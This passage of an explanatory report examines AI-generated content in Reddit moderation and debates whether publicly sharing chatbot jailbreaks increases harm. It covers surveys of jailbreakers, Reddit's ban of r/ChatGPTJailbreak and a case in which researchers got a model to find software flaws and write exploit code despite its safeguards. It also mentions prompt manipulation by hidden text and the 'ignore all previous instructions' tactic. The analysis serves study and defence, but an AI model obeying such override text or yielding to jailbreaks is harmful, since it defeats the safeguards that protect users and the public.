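The complaints depended on what each community was for. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts pointed out that members come to practise writing, and typing a request into ChatGPT gives them no practice. On r/explainlikeimfive, where people explain difficult subjects in simple terms, even correct AI answers were unwelcome because members want explanations in somebody's own words. Moderators of r/AskHistorians were more worried about errors. AI answers came with invented citations, which made them look well researched and so easier to believe.

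Moderators of the largest subreddits also described organised attacks. Automated accounts using ChatGPT attacked r/AskHistorians, and the volunteers had to ask Reddit's staff to stop them. A moderator of r/news described an attempt to sway opinion with accounts that had built up karma, the points users earn on Reddit, by posting automated comments. Some communities require a minimum karma before a user can post, so AI comments can help a fake account meet that requirement. On r/CryptoCurrency, companies disguised advertisements for a coin as a member's research.

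Some moderators did not consider AI a crisis. The r/CryptoCurrency moderator thought the problem had calmed down since early 2023, and the researchers rated both r/changemyview moderators' concern as low. Some moderators also saw good uses for AI. One from r/AskHistorians would accept an answer that a German historian had written and then translated with ChatGPT. The r/opensource ban of 2026 ruled out this use.

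### How they recognised AI text

The researchers left out the most specific signs to avoid helping people evade detection, but described four general kinds. The weaknesses in the last column are not from the interviews.

| Sign | Moderators who mentioned it | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording or form | 12 | A post repeats its point without supporting it | Some people write like this, and newer models may not |
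| The account's history | 6 | A member's prose style suddenly changes | New members have no history |
| A break with the community's style | 4 | An oddly formal answer on r/AskHistorians | Newcomers don't know the style yet |
| False or incoherent information | 4 | A 16th-century French painter nobody on r/museum has heard of | People make mistakes too, and only an expert may notice |

Six moderators also pasted suspicious posts into detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text, but they only partly trusted the results. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts found that one detector flagged every poem, apparently because poems are short. At r/changemyview, moderators used several checks and always tried to talk to the user before deciding.

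This care takes time. AI answers tend to be long, and a moderator has to read all of one to judge it, although the person who posted it may have spent only a few seconds on it. On r/explainlikeimfive, moderators sometimes watched an account for a while before acting because they didn't want to ban an innocent person. Three of the 15 moderators mentioned that AI had increased their workload. Seven relied partly on reports from members, which creates another problem because members also accuse each other of using AI during arguments.

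The moderators admitted they made mistakes but had no way to count them. The r/news moderator thought they removed the obvious cases but said "there has to be a lot that we're missing". Most of the 15 were still confident in their methods and seemed unaware that these might be biased. Lloyd and colleagues warn that suspicion may fall more often on newcomers, ethnic minorities and people writing in a second language.

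Seven moderators reported less AI content after they introduced a rule. Some members probably stopped once they knew the rule, but others may have begun hiding their AI use better. A moderator who relies on visible signs would see the same decline in either case.

### Why a good detector can accuse the wrong people

Suppose a community receives 1,000 posts, of which AI wrote 50. A detector catches 80% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 40 AI posts and about 48 of the 950 human posts (950 × 0.05 = 47.5). More than half of its flags are false, even though it correctly leaves 95% of human posts unflagged.

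This is called the base-rate problem. Human posts are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among AI posts. Let *p* be the share of posts that AI wrote, *s* the share of AI posts that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human posts that it wrongly flags. The share of accusations that are correct is:

(*s* × *p*) / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

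The table applies this to 1,000 posts, with a detector that catches 80% of the AI posts in every case.

| AI posts | Human posts wrongly flagged | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 50 | 5% | 40 | 48 | 45% |
| 200 | 5% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 50 | 1% | 40 | 10 | 80% |

The same detector can thus be useful in a community full of AI posts and harmful in one that has hardly any. Moderators can also improve the results by testing only posts that look suspicious. If members report 60 posts and AI wrote half of them, the detector would flag 24 of the 30 AI posts and only one or two of the 30 human ones. That supports the layered approach at r/changemyview, but only if the layers make different mistakes. If members and the detector both flag stiff, formal English, the second check adds little.

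An average error rate also doesn't show whether the detector wrongly flags some groups more often than others. Suppose people writing in a second language wrote 100 of the 950 human posts, and the detector wrongly flagged 20% of those. These writers would receive 20 of the 48 false accusations, despite writing only about a tenth of the human posts.

Checking each flag by hand protects these people but takes volunteers' time. At ten minutes each, the 88 flagged posts in the original example would take almost 15 hours to check, and ten AI posts would still go undetected.

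### What has changed since 2023

The signs of AI content that moderators described in 2023 came from models that vendors have since replaced. One of the two r/changemyview moderators in the study expected little trouble from AI trolling because trolls on the forum were easy to recognise. Just over a year later, the University of Zurich team's AI comments went unnoticed there for four months.

Most of the research on how well people recognise AI text and images is no newer than the interviews. Lloyd and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 to 2023 in which people could not reliably tell AI text or faces from real ones and relied on misleading cues. Better models have probably made casual judgements harder since then, though people who use chatbots every day may have learned to recognise their style.

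People's confidence that they can recognise AI text is a poor guide to their accuracy. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, surveyed 217 users of sites such as Reddit, Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Zhihu. Many thought they could recognise AI text, but the survey didn't test them, and in longer interviews several people admitted they often couldn't. About half of the respondents ignored posts they suspected of being AI-generated. A writer wrongly suspected of using AI can therefore lose readers even if no moderator removes anything.

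Early detectors of AI text were unreliable. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023 because of low accuracy. Lloyd and colleagues cite later research in which commercial detectors did no better than chance, and an earlier study that found bias against non-native English speakers. Researchers have had more success with specific kinds of writing, such as news articles and scientific abstracts. But some of those methods estimate how much AI text a large collection contains, which doesn't help a moderator decide whether to remove a particular post.

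Newer detectors may be much better than those the moderators tried, especially on long, unedited passages. Before relying on one, a moderator would need to know how often it wrongly flags short comments from the community's members. Moderators could measure this by running the detector on the subreddit's comments from before ChatGPT existed, since every flag would be false.

### Marks of origin

Vendors can mark content when their models produce it, which avoids guessing from style. Images and videos can carry a signed record in the file or a faint pattern in the picture itself. Text copied from a chat window has no file to hold a record, so a text watermark has to be in the words. The model slightly favours certain words over others in a secret pattern, and software that has the pattern can test whether the pattern occurs more often than chance would explain.

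Short comments contain too few words for a reliable watermark test, and rewriting or translating a text can destroy the watermark. People who run an open-weight model at home can usually turn the watermark off. Moderators also depend on their platform to read any marks, and Gao and colleagues do not list Reddit among the platforms that do.

Even so, marks could make false accusations much less likely. If 30% of AI posts carried a readable mark and no human post did, moderators in the earlier example would find 15 of the 50 AI posts and accuse nobody falsely. They would miss the other 35, probably including those whose posters had tried hardest to hide their use of AI, so a missing mark would not prove that a post was human-made. A genuine mark might show only that someone had used AI for a small edit, such as removing a lamp post from a photograph, which many communities would allow.

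Communities can also ask members to prove that they did the work. Lloyd and colleagues expect this to become more common, and mention an old custom on anonymous forums of members photographing themselves with a dated piece of paper. Image models can now produce such a photograph. Drafts or a series of sketches are harder to fake, but also more work for honest newcomers to provide.

### Who does the work

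Pang and colleagues argue that AI has made unpaid moderation much harder to sustain. Users in their study expected moderators to check where posts came from and whether they were accurate, and 38 survey respondents asked for stricter controls. People who mostly read posts were generally more relaxed about AI than those who wrote them, but they also expected platforms or moderators to deal with misinformation.

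The only moderator interviewed, who had used such sites for 12 years, described colleagues as "stretched thin" and said they "can't promise the content we moderate is from human or AI users". The moderator's community banned AI content, but the moderator also struggled to decide what to do when some members posted AI-generated diagrams that explained a scientific idea well. Another moderator, who answered the survey but declined an interview, wrote that AI was "contaminating" Reddit.

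One interview is weak evidence that workloads have generally risen, and only three of the 15 moderators in 2023 had mentioned an increase. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that they heard from too few moderators. Volunteers who have given up are also the hardest to recruit for a study, so interviews may understate the problem.

The number of posts to check has fallen on some sites. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, received 108,563 new questions in November 2022, the month ChatGPT launched, and 25,566 in December 2024. Pang and colleagues think AI sped up a decline that also had other causes. Fewer questions may not make moderation easier, because if experienced members also leave, fewer people remain who can recognise a plausible wrong answer. Activity in socially oriented Reddit communities seems to have held up better, which gives their moderators a good reason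 to protect conversation between people.

Pang and colleagues conclude that platforms should take primary responsibility for governing content, such as by requiring labels on AI posts and letting users block these posts with one click. Both measures still require someone to identify unlabelled AI posts. Platforms can use information that volunteers lack, such as how quickly an account writes or whether 50 accounts share a connection. Lloyd and colleagues suggest showing moderators how long a member spent editing a post, though they recognise that this would reduce members' privacy.

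### The strike at Stack Overflow

Many of Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators went on strike in June 2023 over a disagreement about who bears the risk of mistakes. The volunteers had banned AI-generated answers, and the company had then limited their power to remove posts they suspected of breaking the ban.

Because AI text is hard to detect, both the company and its moderators have a case. If moderators remove posts on weak evidence, they will punish many innocent people, and a company that needs new members has good reason to prevent that. But if moderators may act only on proof, they can enforce their ban mainly against people who admit to using AI, because a text rarely contains proof of who wrote it.

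Moderators could have avoided part of this dilemma by removing wrong or unhelpful answers, whoever wrote them. That works on a site for facts, but an expert takes longer to find the error in a convincing answer than to notice a familiar AI phrase. It would not work on r/WritingPrompts, where even a good story defeats the purpose if a model wrote it. The ban may also have done harm. Lloyd and colleagues cite research in which banning generative AI on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, reduced the number and quality of questions and answers.

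### Reddit's measures against AI marketing

In May 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, called unwanted AI content "the worry I hear most often these days". Reddit has since given its volunteer moderators more help. In March 2026 it announced a training system for new moderators and AI suggestions for which reason to give when removing a post (PiunikaWeb, 2026). It also improved Post Guidance, which warns people that a link breaks a community's rules before they post it. This saves moderators from having to remove the post and members from being surprised by the removal, but it mainly helps people who want to follow the rules.

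In July Reddit acted against a newer kind of spam, in which companies post disguised marketing in the hope that chatbots will repeat it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). Chatbots cite Reddit unusually often, and both OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, pay for access to its discussions. A fake mattress recommendation can therefore be worth posting even if no member of the subreddit reads it. Ubergizmo's *Reddit Uses AI To Combat AI-Generated Fake Content* (2026) describes Reddit's response as a new strategy that uses AI to limit the spread of false AI-generated material.

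It makes sense for Reddit to take on this task because it can compare comments across subreddits. A moderator who sees one friendly comment about a mattress can't know that similar comments have appeared in 30 other subreddits. Reddit also has a commercial reason to protect discussions that people believe are genuine, since it sells access to them. Its interests match those of volunteers less closely when AI content spoils a small community's conversation but doesn't harm advertisers or chatbots.

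### How Rules Hub works

Communities have long relied on Automod, a bot that moderators program to act on posts containing certain words or patterns. The scale of moderation makes some automation unavoidable. MIT Technology Review reports that about 22% of submissions to Reddit between March and October 2018, or 17.4 million posts, were removed. But word filters don't account for context. In 2016, they flagged discussions of an offensive remark by Donald Trump for quoting it.

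Rules Hub, which Reddit announced more widely in August 2026, uses a language model to check content against a rule's intent instead. According to *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026), moderators choose which rules the system enforces. For each rule, they decide whether the system sends a suspected violation to their review queue, hides it until someone reviews it, or removes it automatically. They can also test a rule on older posts before turning it on and read logs of why the system acted.

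After the test in more than 700 communities, Reddit opened the tool to new subreddits and planned a wider release for later in 2026. New subreddits have no Automod settings to replace, but they have few old posts to test rules on. Reddit conceded that the tool was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), the company promised not to change current enforcement until moderators had helped test and prove the replacement.

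The number of communities in the test doesn't measure how well the tool worked, and the published accounts of the launch give no figures for how many violations it caught or how many innocent posts it flagged. The evidence against it is also thin. In the newsletter item *Reddit mods*, Scott quotes a moderator who found that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules, and a Reddit executive who admitted that it was "not even close" to replacing Automod.

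Rules Hub is also limited in enforcing rules that depend on whether AI wrote a post. A language model can probably tell whether a joke is an insult, because the answer is in the text and the surrounding conversation. To enforce a ban on AI-written stories, the model has to guess from the style, as the volunteers did in 2023, and it faces the same base-rate problem. It would do better with rules about visible features of a post, such as a requirement that posts labelled as AI art name the service that made it, but it could not reliably find unlabelled AI art.

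Reddit also hopes better automatic detection will let communities rely less on minimum requirements for karma and account age. Social Media Today quotes the company's argument that these requirements are invisible barriers for real newcomers. Scott objects that they also keep out spammers and people who return with a new account after a ban. The r/news case suggests karma has already become a weaker defence, because automated comments can earn it. Still, communities would be unwise to drop the requirements before they know how many fake accounts the new system lets through.

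### When rules become prompts

A month before Reddit's announcement, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) criticised this general approach, which they call policy-as-prompt, in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. A moderator writes the policy in ordinary language, and a language model receives it as an instruction and applies it to posts. The moderator can then change the policy by writing a new sentence, without retraining the model.

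Part of their objection is technical. A model doesn't follow written instructions reliably enough to guarantee how it will apply a rule, and people can manipulate its decision by hiding text in a post. The model's developer has also set limits, and the platform may add more, all of which are supposed to take priority over what the moderators write.

This could impose a vendor's judgement on communities that have chosen different rules. Suppose a forum for people who use drugs allows frank discussion of doses because silence can lead to overdoses. If the model behind the moderation tool has learned to treat such discussions as dangerous, it might keep flagging them whatever rules the moderators write. Testing the tool on old posts would expose a consistent error like this, but a later model update could introduce a new one.

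The rest of their argument is about how communities govern themselves. When moderators discuss a difficult post, they also learn what their rule means and where it needs to change. If a model decides instead, that discussion may never happen, and the moderators gradually become less familiar with what members are posting. They may also start to write rules that the model can apply well instead of rules that express what the community wants. Some will keep the exact instructions secret to make evasion harder, which leaves members less able to challenge them. Neumann and colleagues add that a model cannot take responsibility for a decision, so members need a person they can appeal to.

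The paper makes an argument and includes no experiment comparing communities before and after they adopt such a tool. It also compares AI with a fairly generous picture of human moderation. Automod removes posts without any deliberation, and the r/opensource ban apparently involved little. Even a panel that discusses every case doesn't help a member who waits a month for an appeal. For many subreddits, the realistic alternative to Rules Hub is a word filter and a queue that nobody has time to read.

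Even so, moderators can get help without giving up the decision. Neumann and colleagues accept that AI may assist moderators, and Rules Hub's option to send posts to the queue fits that role. Queueing saves less time than automatic removal because somebody still has to read each post. Moderators could reserve automatic removal for rules on which the model made few mistakes in their own tests, and keep accusations of undisclosed AI use in the queue. They could also check random samples of the posts the system removed and those it left alone.

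Volunteers will find it harder to keep this control if they can no longer choose their tools. The Next Web reports that Reddit is restricting outside access to its data and moving third-party apps to its own developer platform, with a $1 million fund to help developers switch. A community that dislikes how Rules Hub interprets its rules may then need Reddit's permission to use another tool.

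## Whether public jailbreak sharing increases harm

Vendors forbid jailbreaking, but they can read the jailbreaks that people post online. A public jailbreak may help a vendor fix its model, help other people misuse it, or both.

### Who jailbreaks and why

Many ordinary users have tried to get round a chatbot's refusal. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, a sample that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Just over a third used a chatbot at least once a week, and the researchers analysed answers from 906 of them.

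When asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, 351 people said that one had. Of these, 231 (about two-thirds) had then tried to make it produce what it had refused. Those 231 were about 28% of everyone who answered the question.

Of the jailbreakers, 129 did it to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 for entertainment, and 120 to get specific information. Many gave more than one reason. One person was writing a book that included a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misread an innocent request. Men made up 73% of the jailbreakers and 57% of the sample.

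The survey found that curiosity is a common motive for jailbreaking, but it can't establish that harmful intent is rare. The questionnaire didn't list a malicious motive, and few people would volunteer one. If 1% of jailbreakers meant harm, a group of 231 would include only two or three of them. The survey also defined jailbreaking broadly, counting someone who politely rephrased a question the same as someone who copied a long prompt from a forum, whether or not the attempt worked.

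People who publish jailbreaks are a much smaller group. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025), in *Summon a demon and bind it*, interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch. The interviewees included researchers at large technology companies, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Many were mainly curious or having fun, while some hoped to make the models safer.

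These early jailbreakers had their own norms. They published their results, built on each other's ideas and were careful to give credit. One interviewee, who had collected examples in a blog post, insisted that most of the examples were other people's work. All the jailbreakers denied wanting to do harm.

That denial is less informative than it looks, because Inie and colleagues recruited people who were active in public discussions. Their definition of what they were studying also included openness and the absence of malice. Someone who sells jailbreaks to fraudsters would have been hard to recruit and would not have fitted the definition.

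### The case for sharing in public

Supporters of open sharing argue that vendors learn from it. According to Inie's team, the accounts of a few very active jailbreakers soon became a resource for AI developers, who urgently needed people with the same skills.

Public jailbreaks also let users test companies' claims about their products. Vendors decide who may test their safeguards, but people who post jailbreaks on launch day do so without approval. RoboRhythms' opinion piece *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* called the forum an "informal stress test" and argued that vendors dislike such places because they reveal how fragile the safeguards are.

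On this view, secrecy favours serious attackers. A criminal who finds a jailbreak has every reason to hide it, and if everyone else keeps quiet too, the criminal keeps the advantage and the public gets no warning. RoboRhythms added that members of an open forum can challenge reckless ideas, which is less likely in a private group of people who already agree.

*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) argues that ordinary people can use jailbreaks in public to resist bots on social media. It reproduces a popular screenshot in which an account spreading falsehoods about the war in Ukraine turns out to be a language model, but labels the screenshot unverified. This method depends on sharing because it works only if many people know it, but the people who run the bots can read the same posts and prepare for the jailbreaks.

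Supporters of sharing jailbreaks publicly often compare them with flaws in ordinary software, which researchers commonly publish. Anthropic accepts that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Thousands of companies may run the same faulty program, and each has to know about the flaw to install a repair. But when a vendor runs a model on its own servers, only the vendor can repair it, so a private report may achieve the same result. The comparison works better when the vendor ignores private reports, or when businesses have built the model into their own products and need to know how far they can trust it.

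### The case against

Opponents object that sharing gives the work of a few people to many who could not have done it themselves. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that 803 accounts had shared over about a year. Nearly four-fifths of the accounts shared only one, but 28 refined theirs for more than 100 days, and anyone who copied those prompts benefited without doing the same work.

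Communities also identify which jailbreaks work. Fortune (2023) described an early site where visitors could add jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Voting makes a collection more useful to vendors looking for weaknesses, but it also spares would-be fraudsters the trial and error that might have made them give up.

The harm from sharing depends on how much beginners need the help. Inie and colleagues pointed out that people can now attack computer systems in ordinary language, without knowing how to program. They cite an experiment with 92 people in which participants without technical training jailbroke models effectively, although participants who thought they knew more about jailbreaking tended to do better. If beginners can invent jailbreaks themselves, a public post adds little. Vendors have strengthened their safeguards since then, so a beginner today probably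 depends more on other people's work.

### How long a posted jailbreak keeps working

The two sides disagree partly because a public jailbreak reaches more people but may stop working sooner. Let *n* be the number of people who have a jailbreak, *h* the share who use it to do harm, and *t* the number of days before the vendor repairs the weakness. The total days of misuse are then:

*n* × *h* × *t*

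Suppose someone posts a jailbreak, 10,000 people copy it, 1% of them mean harm, and the vendor fixes the weakness after ten days. Those 100 people account for 1,000 person-days of misuse. If the finder had instead passed it to 20 criminals, and the vendor had taken 200 days to notice, the total would have been 4,000. In this example, posting does less harm if the vendor fixes the weakness in under 40 days.

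Supporters of openness tend to compare publishing a jailbreak with criminals keeping it secret, which makes publication look less harmful. Opponents compare it with the finder telling only the vendor, which makes publication look more harmful, because a private report would have led to almost no misuse unless someone else had found the same jailbreak.

Publishing a jailbreak doesn't guarantee that the vendor will fix it quickly. One of the most effective prompts that Shen and colleagues tested had been online for more than 240 days. A ChatGPT update in November 2023 then made most of the prompts they retested nearly useless, which suggests that a vendor can close many known weaknesses at once.

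A fix for an open-weight model may never reach many of its users. OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025, and a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator promptly published a way past their safeguards (Dataconomy, 2025). OpenAI could learn from this for its next model. Among users who had already downloaded the models, the jailbreak mattered mainly to those who lacked the skill to remove the safeguards themselves.

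### Reddit closes r/ChatGPTJailbreak

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025. The subreddit had more than 229,000 members by then, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), up from about 13,500 when Shen's team studied it in 2023. This growth suggests wide interest, but membership figures don't show how many people posted jailbreaks, used them or only read about them.

Visitors found a notice saying the community had broken Rule 8, which covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. The notice gave no further explanation, and users said there had been no warning. The rule is an odd fit, because a jailbreak for ChatGPT interferes with OpenAI's product and has no obvious effect on Reddit. Some users guessed that Reddit wanted to protect its deals to supply data to AI companies, but nobody has confirmed this.

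A more detailed explanation would have helped other communities. Moderators of a forum about AI security, for instance, can't tell from the notice whether Reddit objected to jailbreaks in general, to particular posts or to something else members did.

It is also unclear where the members went. PiunikaWeb wrote that Discord servers were "filling up" with them and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gave no figures and named no one who had moved. RoboRhythms also claimed that jailbreaking had simply moved elsewhere. Both accounts were published too soon after the ban, or offered too little evidence, to show how many members carried on. The banned communities that researchers have followed shared political beliefs or hostility towards the same targets, so they are a poor guide to what curious chatbot users do.

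If the most committed members did move to Discord, vendors may have lost more than they gained. Discord servers can require an invitation, so vendors' staff might no longer see new jailbreaks as they appear. Casual readers would also have more trouble finding jailbreaks, which is what opponents of sharing want. Nobody outside the vendors can judge whether the loss outweighs the gain without knowing how many useful warnings the vendors used to get from the subreddit.

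### X changes its terms

X announced new terms of service in the same week, and PiunikaWeb inferred, mainly from the timing, that major platforms were coordinating. It also said that GitHub was removing collections of jailbreaks, but gave no example.

X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company's own summary, said that the new terms would apply from January 15, 2026 and would contain "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services", but it didn't mention jailbreaks. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* compared the new terms with the 2024 version and found that the list of misuse now named jailbreaking among the forbidden ways of bypassing the platform's controls. PiunikaWeb reported that users who broke the clause could lose their accounts.

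X offers the chatbot Grok on its own platform, so its clause resembles a vendor's usage policy and protects X's own safeguards. It doesn't obviously stop someone from posting on X about a weakness in another company's model. Reddit, by contrast, closed a forum for discussing how to jailbreak another company's product. A rule like Reddit's affects public knowledge much more, because it can silence people who merely report a flaw.

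### What real conversations show about spread

Members of jailbreak communities were keeping some prompts secret well before Reddit's ban. In 2023 Shen and colleagues found that some sharers on Discord had asked others to keep prompts off public platforms to avoid detection, and that one family of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit. These sharers evidently expected a jailbreak to stop working sooner if it became public, which supports the view that vendors learn from public posts.

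A later study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), searched 2.2 million chatbot conversations for signs that users were getting better at jailbreaking. Some of the conversations came from hacking events and from a site where people shared their strangest exchanges. Software scored the messages for toxicity. The researchers counted a jailbreak as successful if both the user's and the model's messages were toxic, and as failed if only the user's were. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures.

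In a sample of about 104,000 conversations, jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations on measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and predictability. In the only large collection with dates, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same over time, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way.

That drop measured −0.217 on Cliff's delta, a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no difference. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen reply from after the change would be less toxic than one from before it about 61% of the time. Creo and colleagues attribute the improvement to updates to OpenAI's models. They conclude that vendors are not in an endless arms race with ordinary users, who seem to have reached a limit.

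This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about dangerous misuse than the number of conversations suggests. A polite request for help with a cyberattack would count as a normal conversation, while a user who swore at a chatbot and got an insult back would count as having successfully jailbroken it. Stable complexity also doesn't prove that methods stayed the same, because a new trick can be as simple as an old one. The improvement happened more than three years ago, on models that vendors have since replaced.

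The study also didn't compare people who had read public jailbreaks with people who hadn't. Supporters of openness could say that public posts helped OpenAI make the June 2023 improvement, and opponents could reply that harmful replies would have fallen further if nobody had posted jailbreaks. The data fit both arguments, but they are evidence against the idea that sharing was making ordinary users steadily more effective.

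Creo and colleagues worry more about their own profession. Researchers can develop methods that ordinary users would never think of, and users could copy these from a published paper before vendors adapt. If that is right, a forum of hobbyists may be less dangerous than a careless conference paper, and a rule aimed only at forums would not address the larger risk.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 a single report of a jailbreak led to one of the world's most capable models being taken offline. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) is the company's account. Anthropic released two models on June 9, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, who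 used it to defend computer systems.

Pliny soon claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and posted examples. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reported that the examples concerned cybersecurity and chemistry, and that Anthropic denied they proved a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. By contrast, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

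The U.S. government acted on a different report, about a way Amazon researchers had found to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On June 12, three days after the release, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

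According to ITWeb Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The government feared that military intelligence services in countries such as Russia and China could use the models. In its client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

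Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. A selected group of U.S. organisations regained Mythos 5 on June 26, the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Tom's Hardware pointed out that a single classifier against a single technique had ended an 18-day standoff. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

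### What counted as a jailbreak

Anthropic did not dispute that the Amazon researchers had got past a safeguard, but it argued that this was not serious enough to justify withdrawing the model. Its argument depends on its classifiers deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. The company calls this buffer a safety margin and made it unusually wide for Fable 5. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous.

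| Kind of jailbreak | What it unlocks | Anthropic's view of Fable 5 on June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests within the safety margin, or ambiguous ones | All the jailbreaks reported so far were of this kind |
| Narrow and harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | The company expected people to find some |
| Universal | A wide range of harmful behaviours | Nobody had found one, though expert testers were still looking |

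The company's best evidence was its report that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If so, jailbreaking Fable 5 gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the day of the order, Anthropic also argued that no vendor can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. It wrote that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, vendors would have to stop releasing new models almost entirely. This is a sound objection to the order as a general rule, but a less convincing reason to dismiss the government's concern on June 12, because officials had to decide whether a method that worked on minor flaws might also work on serious ones.

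Outsiders have little basis for judging that concern. Anthropic said that the government's letter contained no specific details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote on X after the controls ended that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic also said that government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the order looks like an overreaction, but this account of the researchers' opinion comes from Anthropic.

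Both sides of the dispute over sharing can cite the episode. Closing every jailbreak forum would not have prevented it, because the report came from a large company's researchers. But because the details stayed among Amazon, Anthropic and the government, millions of people lost access to a model for reasons they could not check. Anyone could at least inspect Pliny's examples, even if experts disagreed about what they proved.

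### A scale for severity

Anthropic concluded that vendors and governments needed a common way to rate jailbreaks. Shortly after Fable 5 returned, the company published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, that it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

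Four scores determine the level:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work that could do severe damage |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and tasks |
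| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill an attack still requires | The user needs great skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the vendor has no quick fix or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with others. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

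The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it is used. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, because every security scanner already looks for Log4Shell.

By this standard, the Amazon method would presumably have rated CJS-0, since Anthropic says that weaker models could do the same things. But Anthropic drafted the scale just after arguing that the government had overreacted, and it made the main point of that argument decisive in the scale. This doesn't make the criterion wrong, but it is a good reason for outsiders to test the comparison with other models before they accept a low rating.

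A jailbreak's score depends partly on whether its finder publishes it, because the score includes discoverability. Suppose two researchers independently find the same jailbreak in two similar models. One reports it only to the vendor, while the other posts it on a forum. The methods are equally powerful, broad and easy to use, but the first scores zero for discoverability and the second gets the maximum. The post could be enough to move the jailbreak up a level, which should bring a faster response from the vendor.

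Rating a published jailbreak as more severe than a secret one makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, because more people can use a published method. But a score of zero is reliable only while the method stays secret. The vendor usually can't know whether a criminal has also found it, which is the situation that supporters of openness worry about. A vendor could also lower a rating by persuading the finder to stay silent, without fixing the vulnerability.

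The scale doesn't measure a post's benefits to the public, such as warning businesses that rely on the model. If governments begin to act on the ratings, a person who publishes a jailbreak could also get the blame for a suspension, even though the vendor left the weakness in place. People who publish for the reasons Inie's interviewees gave may then decide publishing isn't worth the risk.

The scale covers only hacking, so it can't rate most of the misuse that community moderators deal with, such as a jailbreak that gets an image model to make a fake nude of a classmate. Rating that kind of jailbreak would require different definitions of the axes. The scale measures capability gain against what experts can already do, but making a fake nude requires no expertise, and the image harms the victim even if many other tools could have made it.

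### Whether private reports are replacing public posts

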